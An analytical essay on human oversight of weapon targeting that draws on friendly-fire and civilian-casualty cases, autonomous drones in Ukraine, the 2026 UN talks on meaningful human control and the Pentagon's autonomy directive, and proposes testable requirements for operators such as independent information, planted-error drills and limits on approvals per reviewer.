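The experiments therefore don't reliably show how often a real crew would miss a wrong identification. They are better evidence of what changes the chance of catching one, particularly where different kinds of people respond alike. Kogler's soldiers had military training, live ammunition and an accurate account of the aid's faults, but they still shot about half of the friendly targets it failed to recognise.

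## Would taking the operator out be safer?

Even if people often fail to catch a wrong identification, that doesn't show that a weapon deciding by itself would be safer. In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the false missile report came from the equipment, so a battery without a crew would have fired too, and there would have been nobody who might have held back. At Minab, an autonomous missile using the same file would have hit the same school.

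Statistics on the causes of accidents can also mislead. Keating describes a familiar pattern in which automation lowers the total number of errors but raises the share that people cause. Suppose automation cuts a system's errors from 100 to 10, and the number caused by people from 60 to 8. The human share rises from 60 to 80 percent, even though people make far fewer errors. Removing people might eliminate those eight errors, but it would also let through every machine error they now catch.

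### The argument for removal

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of autonomous weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he assumes that people will go on fighting wars. He expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers, to combine more information faster, and to feel no anger or frustration. A robot also has no life to protect, so it could wait for better evidence where a frightened soldier would fire.

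In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin's condition for accepting autonomous weapons is that they outperform soldiers at avoiding noncombatant casualties. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he writes that if they can, there may be a moral imperative to use them. He would confine them to high-intensity wars between states and to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. He calls this "bounded morality", meaning the machine has to behave well only in the situations its designers prepared it for.

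Larry Lewis made a legal version of this argument in a 2018 study for CNA. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, in their choice of weapons and methods, to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Lewis proposed that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. If autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as a feasible precaution, and a commander who had them could be obliged to use them. The article protects civilians, so a lower rate of friendly fire would not create the same duty.

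Heller (2023) adds that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. The cases in Khowst, Uruzgan and northern Iraq support this criticism. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, objects that giving a machine a role that used to rest on human judgment changes the character of war, even if nobody thinks the machine decides as a person does. Error rates can settle whether removing the operator would save lives, but they can't settle this objection, because it would stand even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

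### What a fair comparison would need

Lewis's comparison requires error rates for people and machines facing the same targets in the same conditions. It also requires the number of real enemies that each lets through, because a machine could avoid hitting the wrong target by never firing.

Such a test would have to be long because errors are rare. Suppose people pick the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks. A machine that was no better would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 attacks without a mistake. Showing that the machine was better, at the usual level of confidence, would therefore take roughly 3,000 attacks without an error. Even then, the result would not show how the machine performs in conditions the test left out.

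A weapon's specifications are a poor substitute for such a count. Drones had sharp cameras and weapons designed to limit damage, yet a study of operations in Afghanistan found that their rate of civilian-casualty incidents was ten times that of manned aircraft. CNA attributes this to a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and faith in the drone, which led forces to adopt inadequate procedures. The figure may partly reflect different missions, and it is not evidence for or against autonomy, because people made the decisions for both kinds of aircraft. But it shows that a weapon's results on a test range would not predict how many civilians would die once an army had built its routines around the weapon.

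Obeying the rules is also the wrong measure of safety, because an autonomous weapon could follow the law of war as its programmers had written it down and still kill more civilians than a soldier would. Early self-driving cars had a similar problem. A 2015 study found that they were never at fault in a crash, but were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in one because they did not anticipate other people's bad driving.

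As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the comparison Lewis asked for, though armed forces may hold secret results. The experiments by Holbrook's team and by Kahn and colleagues measured how people respond to a machine's advice, not how well a machine identifies targets, so they do not provide it.

*WGSR-Bench* (2025) comes closer. People recruited from military academies and strategy-gaming communities scored 79.9 points on questions about battlefield situations, while the best AI model tested scored 58.2. Today's models are much stronger, but answering questions about a war game is a different task from deciding whether the figure on a ridge is a fighter or a girl cutting grass.

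### Ramos's case for human judgment

Ray Ramos, whose platoon wounded two of its own Rangers on his authority in 2009, would let weapons select and attack targets by themselves only in what he calls low-clutter places, such as high altitude and the open ocean. He concedes that AI tools might have changed the outcome in 2009, but argues that in close ground combat AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do", however much data and computing power it gets.

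One of his reasons is that machines compare pixels with learned patterns and produce probabilities instead of understanding. This describes how a machine reaches a verdict but not how often the verdict is right. Soldiers are uncertain too, and a stated probability has some advantages. In Uruzgan, people went from reporting a "possible rifle" to reporting dozens of armed men within two minutes. Software could have kept the word "possible" in the report.

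He also argues that machines cannot judge from context whether a figure at an upstairs window is hanging out laundry or preparing to fire. This is too strong as a claim about what AI can never do. Current general-purpose models can describe such a scene and list the innocent explanations. Even the older models in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military rules, did well on positive identification and hostile intent, and the best of them answered more than 93 percent of questions correctly in most categories. But the questions were written, so the models did not have to observe the scene themselves.

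Ramos's distinction between tidy and cluttered wars has better support. *WARBENCH* (2026) put nine language models through simulated military decisions. All of them did best in conventional wars between states and worse in counter-insurgency, where fighters may wear no uniform and may include children or old people. The researchers suspect that the models' training data contained more about conventional wars. If so, the problem would be one of data, which Ramos says it is not.

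The most capable AI models run in data centres, so a weapon that relies on one needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. The small computers that fit in a cheap drone run much simpler software. An impressive answer from a leading chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how a drone will behave.

Ramos makes a stronger point when he notes that war is adversarial and that enemies deliberately blend into their surroundings. An error rate measured last month may not hold once the enemy changes tactics. If every drone runs the same software, a disguise that fools one will fool them all until someone changes the code. The same would be true of a trick that makes civilians look like fighters. Soldiers fall for tricks too, but they differ from one another and can change their minds during a fight.

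He thinks telling objects apart in the air is straightforward, which is too optimistic. The Tornado was in the air when a computer misclassified it as a missile. CNA also favours starting with easier settings, including air defence, but warns that friendly fire remains a risk there. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) distinguishes weapons by what they target instead of where they are used. Weapons that attack only equipment can rely on the distinct markers of a type of vehicle or missile, and some of those targets have nobody on board. The type of target is a better guide than the location, though it does not help when both sides fly similar aircraft.

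### Petrov and the attacks that did not happen

The usual example of a person stopping a machine's error is Stanislav Petrov. On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that the country was on alert for retaliation because, three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people.

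Petrov had only minutes to decide, and he later said he was not certain. He reasoned that an American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and the ground radars, which worked differently from the satellite sensors, showed nothing. He treated the warning as false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as missile launches.

Petrov had an independent check, which the Patriot crews and the captain of the Vincennes either lacked or did not use. Engineers could have written both of his reasons into the software, by requiring radar confirmation and by treating a very small attack as suspect. They had not, and a person was valuable there because he could use reasons they had left out. But Petrov also relied on his expectation of what an attack would look like. Captain Wickson likewise relied on an expectation, that no friendly helicopters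 could be in the zone, and this contributed to the deaths of 26 people. People were also in the loop when Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner in the same month as Petrov's decision.

Petrov is not the only person to have caught an error. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, the captain of USS Sides decided that Flight 655 was no threat, and helicopter pilots over Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw bright clothing. These cases are known for unusual reasons. The Sides captain's decision was recorded because another ship's crew shot the airliner down, killing 290 people, and the boarding became public because four people talked to CNN.

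Most prevented attacks leave no wreckage or bereaved families, so nobody orders an inquiry. The person who held fire may never learn whether the target was friendly, and may not think of the moment as a decision. If a report exists, it may be secret, and the unit has little reason to publicize how close it came to attacking the wrong target.

This gap in the record distorts any judgment of operators. As a made-up example, suppose operators in each of two armies are asked to approve 1,000 wrong identifications.

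| | Careful army | Careless army |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifications that operators stop | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong attacks that follow | 100 | 900 |
| Share of investigated attacks in which the human check failed | 100% | 100% |

An investigator who reads only the files on wrong attacks will find that the human check failed every time in both armies. Yet removing the operators would let through 900 more errors in the careful army and only 100 more in the careless one. It is therefore impossible to tell from the failures between 1988 and 2026 whether real armies are more like the careful one or the careless one. To find out, armed forces would have to record the occasions when someone held fire and then establish what the target had been.

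### Drones that select their own targets

The record of autonomous weapons has different gaps, because little of it is public and most of that comes from people at war. The clearest case is the Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and fatally wounded Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, a Ukrainian account of the *New York Times* investigation. The small, plane-like drone was heading for a gas station when it hit a wall and exploded. These were the first civilian deaths Ukraine has attributed to a Russian drone with this kind of experimental autonomous targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

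Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the newspaper's evidence. The drone, a Molniya, was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could control them. The drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed what kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

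The evidence that the drone was autonomous is strong but comes largely from one side. Reporters photographed the computers in the wreckage of two drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described the same design, a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He warned that drone detectors would no longer save people, since they cannot pick up a drone that sends no signals. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that these drones were already flying over the region in large numbers.

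The strike does not show that software misidentifies targets more often than people do. Russian operators had chosen to attack a gas station, and the drone apparently failed to fly around a building on the way to it. An operator with live video might have steered around the building, or seen the people and turned away, or attacked anyway. But the drone had no radio link, so nobody could call it off or see its video. The lack of video makes error rates hardest to collect for weapons of this design, and the Russians would have struggled to learn how often such drones pick the wrong object.

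A test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 had the same weakness. Ukrainian forces sent out ten quadcopters in what their makers called "Terminator mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Afterwards, ordinary drones with human pilots inspected the area and found what he described as a couple of dead soldiers and a truck.

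24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody has released video or other direct proof, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies its report with "if confirmed". Even if the account is accurate, the drones were meant to destroy whatever they found in the zone. The people who drew the zone had in effect identified the targets by assuming that everyone inside it was an enemy. Inspecting the bodies afterwards could not show whether one of the soldiers had been trying to surrender.

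According to 24 Канал, that test was not repeated because Ukraine's rules effectively require a person to make the final decision. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st unmanned systems regiment said his unit does not use drones that choose and hit targets without an operator. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told *The Times* of London that Ukraine had spent recent months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He said it had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. Outsiders cannot easily check his claims, because he was describing his own side's weapon in territory that Ukraine does not control.

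Announcements about "autonomous" weapons can also describe systems that, by the definitions used here, still have a human in the loop. In June 2026 Fedorov, then still minister, praised an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the work of shooting down a Russian Shahed drone. *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* reports that the operator still selects the target and gives the command to strike.

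The main reasons for removing operators from the loop in Ukraine are jamming, which cuts the link between pilot and drone, and attacks on the pilots themselves, not accuracy. One Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, and frontline units were at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. An army in that position may adopt autonomous weapons even if they identify targets less reliably than its pilots do.

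## What meaningful human control would have to require

An army that keeps its operators still has to decide what they need to catch a mistake. That standard is usually called meaningful human control. Article 36, a small British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in April 2013, when it pressed the UK government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

*Key elements of meaningful human control*, a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, assumes that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. It also assumes that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The paper then lists what control needs: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; a person who can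 judge and act in time; and someone who is accountable.

The second assumption fits the Patriot operator who ordered the launchers to ready on 2 April 2003. But the list covers only what operators should have, and it cannot show beforehand whether they will use it. The crew of the Vincennes had accurate information on their consoles and did not use it.

### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgment"

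Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a text.

By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit which types of target a weapon can engage by itself, and where, for how long and how many times it can do so. They should make sure that someone can deactivate it in time and that a person assesses the legal obligations. They should also "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

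Stop Killer Robots welcomed the last of these in March 2026 and called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. But that line does not specify any measure or required result, so a state could comply by giving its operators a lecture.

The United States objected to the word "control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead in March 2026 and argued that existing law requires no fixed standard of control. Good faith is a weak protection against misidentification. For example, the investigator of the Kabul strike found that the people who killed ten civilians had made an honest mistake.

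At the final drafting session, from 31 August to 4 September, delegates argued over whether to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the exchange. Israel wanted the change because the old order could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Bangladesh worried that allowing "indirect" control would make the human role merely remote or procedural.

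Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. It said that air-defence threats arrive within seconds, so a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. This is true of the last seconds, but much of what went wrong with Patriot in 2003 happened earlier, when planners set up no safe corridors near Karbala and a battery went into action without its communications equipment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, avoided this problem by arguing that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself.

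States adopted the report by consensus overnight, with the new word order. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding and that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But states removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the draft's requirements on testing and reliable identification essential to meaningful human control.

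It is unclear whether the line on automation bias stayed in the text. At the start of September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging states to keep the draft's references to "preventing and mitigating bias". Its later list of the main deletions does not include them. When the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report, he spoke only of a broad range of measures to reduce risk, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording on control sets no new legal standard, according to the United Nations' transcript of the closing day.

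The text also covers fewer weapons than its wording on control suggests. It concerns only those that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In den Bosch told delegates that the test is what a system can do, so a Patriot battery might count even when its crew approves each shot. The text would not cover a piloted F-15, a drone flown from Nevada or a Tomahawk aimed at recorded coordinates. It would therefore not have protected most of the people killed by mistake in the cases described here, because a person had chosen the target.

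The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. By September, 70 of the existing treaty's parties already supported negotiations, but even a majority like this cannot overrule an objection.

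### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment, not a human in the loop. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It wrote that judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, not manual control of it.

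The directive is more specific about engineering. Weapons must pass realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and the controls must show the system's status. Several of these rules are directly relevant to misidentification. If a display had clearly shown the Gettysburg's crew that their IFF equipment was failing, for example, the lack of a friendly marking would have been weaker evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

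Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select and engage only materiel, such as incoming missiles, not people. Those exemptions rest on the assumption that an operator makes the weapon safer, but they cover the kind of arrangement under which most of the mistakes described here occurred. Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, is not a weapon and falls outside the directive.

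The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons may be about to change. In early June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline passed in early September, and by early December no revised directive appeared to be public. The scope of such a policy is also in dispute because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

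The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new version describes a possible shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. When asked about this, an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both can be true, since the official was describing the present, but the assurance does not specify which decisions are critical.

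### Where in the process control belongs

Scholars disagree about where a human decision does the most good. *Meaning-less human control* (Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, 2021) examined 28 air defence systems. As designers automated more of the work, operators went from finding and assessing targets to supervising a machine, often without knowing how it reached its results and with only seconds to question them. Bode and Watts also argue that states have come to treat this reduced role as normal without debating it. Their survey does not show whether mistakes became more common. The same automation also stops missiles that no crew could stop by hand.

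If pressing the button is such weak evidence of control, control needs another definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

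The Minab strike fails the tracking condition. The building's use as a school was a decisive reason not to attack it. Satellite photographs showed evidence of that use, but nothing in the process responded to the evidence, however many people approved the file. The F/A-18 shootdown looks more like a failure of tracing, because the Patriot officer who gave the order either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher would fire by itself. Both conditions work well for explaining a mistake afterwards, but they are harder to check in advance because nobody can list every fact a weapon might need to respond to.

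In a 2018 study for CNA, Larry Lewis recommended spreading human control over planning, intelligence, identification, the engagement and the review afterwards. Under this approach, an analyst who corrects a file exercises control over every later attack that relies on it. The risk is that each person assumes someone else has checked, as the AWACS crew over Iraq did.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the main human judgment should come before a weapon reaches the field. She calls for "meaningful human certification", in which people test whether a weapon identifies its targets well enough to be used at all. Tests of Patriot had revealed that it misclassified some tracks, which would have given a strict certifier grounds to refuse it, but its developers knew about the faults and did not fully correct them. Even careful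 certification of the Tomahawk would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because the missile flew accurately to where it was aimed.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, keep a person in the decision but vary that person's role. On their scale, the role ranges from choosing the target, to approving the machine's choice, to having limited time to veto it, to no involvement. The levels with the most human control would be the default, but states could agree to exceptions, such as requiring only a veto for systems that defend against incoming missiles. In their scheme, the operator's first job is to act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians.

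Such an exception depends on the machine's identification, which was wrong in both Patriot shootdowns. The ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, also depends on correct identification. But it does address another kind of error, in which a target was once military and no longer is. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians, which is close to what happened to the building in Minab.

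Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two international lawyers, argue that people should keep the decision to attack even where machines comply better with the law. One reason for this view is that the law sets only a minimum, and a soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to. Anyone who accepts the argument should say openly that more people may die as a result if the machine is more accurate. The argument also does not justify having an operator approve a target every 20 seconds, because that person is hardly choosing.

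### Requirements an inspector could test

Inspectors would find it hard to check whether human control is "meaningful", but they could readily check for conditions that help people catch mistakes. The seven conditions below draw on the reform proposals, experiments and failures already described. An armed force could write each one into its orders for a particular weapon, with its own numbers.

| Requirement | What an inspector would look for | Case it might have changed | Cost in speed |
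|---|---|---|---|
| Separate information | A named source that played no part in the first identification | F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | Seconds by data link or radio, hours for a new photograph |
| Enough time | The logged time between seeing the evidence and approving the attack | Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994 | Minutes, which a crew facing a missile may not have |
| A limit on decisions per person | Approvals per reviewer per shift | Gaza target lists, if the account of 20-second checks is right | A shorter list or more reviewers |
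| Authority to refuse | Recorded refusals, and a direct line to whoever approves the attack | Uruzgan, 2010 | Seconds to minutes |
| Current data | A date on every file, and software that blocks approval once a file is too old | Minab, 2026 | Minutes to days per target |
| Training on surprises | The share of exercises that depart from the expected script | Flight 655, 1988 | None in combat, but many training days |
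| Drills with planted errors | The share of planted errors that the crew catches | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | None in combat if crews use simulators |

The requirement for independent sources of information has the best experimental support, since even an imperfect identification aid more than halved the mistaken shots in Kogler's live-fire trial. In the field, it is hard to prove that two sources are independent. An inspector would have to trace each report to its origin, because three radar operators may be repeating one another.

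Time helps only if people use it well, as the eight hours of watching in Kabul showed. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as making them wait for it or decide first. Among 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals, those given these designs followed wrong advice less often than those given the advice with an explanation. Participants also disliked the most effective designs most. Weapon crews might therefore switch such features off or work around them, and nobody has shown that they help in combat.

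There is some evidence from military personnel for limiting how many decisions an operator handles. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and their grasp of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Performance also tended to drop once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The participants were assigning missiles to targets, not checking whether the targets were real, so the number 16 does not carry over to other jobs. An armed force could find the limit for each job by running similar trials.

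The effect of such a limit depends on whether the attacks can wait. Suppose a proper review of a fixed target takes two hours, an invented figure. A list of 1,000 targets then needs 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 reviewers. For a list that staff prepare over weeks, as they did before the war with Iran, the limit requires more staff but need not delay any missile. For targets that appear during a battle, the same limit would mean fewer attacks, and some real enemies would escape.

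Authority to refuse has to exist in practice as well as on paper. Airlines have long trained junior crew to challenge a captain, under the name crew resource management. Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of this training and found that people generally liked it and often learned from it, but its effect on accidents was unclear. In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups came up with more good ideas when a member really disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. Protecting people who already have doubts, like the lawyer in Kandahar, may therefore help more than appointing an official sceptic.

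Counting how often a reviewer refuses targets is a poor test of human control by itself. A reviewer who never refuses may be approving targets without checking them, or may be receiving excellent targets. If a commander demands a quota of refusals, reviewers will meet it whether or not the targets are wrong.

The evidence that outdated data causes harm is stronger than the evidence for any remedy. Telling Bryant and Smith's volunteers that their map was out of date did not help them, so a warning label is probably not enough, and the software should block approval of a target with old data until someone rechecks its file. Militaries have also found it hard to keep promises to update their data. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, partly because databases did not show its current address, officials promised to keep their records of protected buildings up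 to date, but 27 years later the school in Minab was on file as a military site.

Experiencing an aid's failures in training seems to make people check it more. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of a diagnostic aid. Students whose aid had failed during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned that it might fail, but they still did not check everything. This matches Hawley's experience with Patriot crews, though the sample was small and the students were not in combat.

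Planted errors could test whether the other six requirements are working. They also address people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), people looking for tools among other objects missed 7 percent of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Airport security software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and records how many of these weapons they find.

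A planted error is more dangerous on a weapon's console than at an airport, because someone could fire at it or dismiss a real missile as another test. It is safer to plant errors in simulators or in target lists still awaiting approval. Measuring a crew's detection rate precisely also takes many planted errors. If a crew catches 15 of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 51 to 91 percent. If it catches 75 of 100, the interval narrows to about 65 to 83 percent. Crews will probably do better when they suspect a test, so the measured rate is likely to be higher than their usual rate.

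The UN text contains none of these requirements in a form an inspector could apply. The December 2025 draft came closest, with rules on training, realistic testing and the number of engagements.

### Afghanistan after 2009

The best evidence that an armed force at war can reduce such mistakes comes from Afghanistan. NATO headquarters there set up a cell in 2008 to track civilian casualties. In July 2009 General McChrystal issued a directive that restricted air strikes on houses, and commanders told troops under fire from a building to withdraw if they safely could. Investigators visited the scenes of incidents more often, and trainers used their findings.

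The UN mission in Afghanistan counted the civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces.

| Year | All deaths attributed to these forces | Deaths from air attacks | Deaths from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 | 276 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 | 237 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 | 269 |

Total deaths fell by 47 percent over two years, while the number of American troops roughly tripled. Nearly all of the drop was in deaths from air attacks, which were the main focus of the new restrictions. This makes it more likely that the restrictions helped, since a general change in the war would probably have affected other deaths too.

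The figures do not show that people became better at identifying targets, because some of the fall must reflect forces dropping fewer bombs, including on houses that did contain fighters. The counts also combine misidentification with harm to bystanders. The attack in Uruzgan came seven months after the directive, but helicopters carried it out against vehicles on an open road, so a rule about houses did not apply.

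Many soldiers complained that the restrictions put them in danger. American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, but the number of troops grew by a similar proportion and the fighting was heavier. Lewis, who studied the incidents for the US military, found no sign that the measures had cost allied lives or made operations less effective. He helped develop some of the recommendations, so he was not a detached observer. Still, the Afghan evidence includes a large fall in civilian deaths during an actual war, which a laboratory study cannot provide.

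They were also easy to reverse. They depended on a general who cared about the problem and on staff who recorded what had happened. Later, but before the strikes on Iran, the Pentagon cut most of the posts that did similar work.

### Who takes the blame

An operator without time or information can still be useful to an institution as someone to hold responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. She argues that, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human in an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

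Some supporters of human control want a person there partly so that someone can be held responsible. At the UN talks, Panama's delegate argued that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon breaks the law. Amoroso and Tamburrini list attracting accountability among the operator's jobs. They also want the operator to have real control, but a government could take the easier course of making the operator accountable without it.

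In the cases described here, scapegoating was less common than Elish's idea might suggest. Commanders did not discipline the Patriot crews, the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike, and the only officer court-martialled over the Black Hawk shootdown was acquitted. More often, so many people had contributed that no one was held responsible. The case of the drone crew over Uruzgan is closer to Elish's idea, because General McHale put much of the blame on them although the controller on the ground had wanted to attack before they arrived. Captain Hodges lost his command over the Gettysburg shootdown, and the Navy spent more than $55 million fixing faults in the equipment his crew had used.

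Whoever decides an operator's working conditions should share responsibility for the operator's mistakes. The people who set staffing levels, approve old files or field a system with known faults usually work far from the launch, and records seldom connect them to it. The requirements above would create such records. If drills show that a crew catches one planted error in five and the commander still relies on its approval, the commander can no longer claim to have expected the crew to catch a real error.
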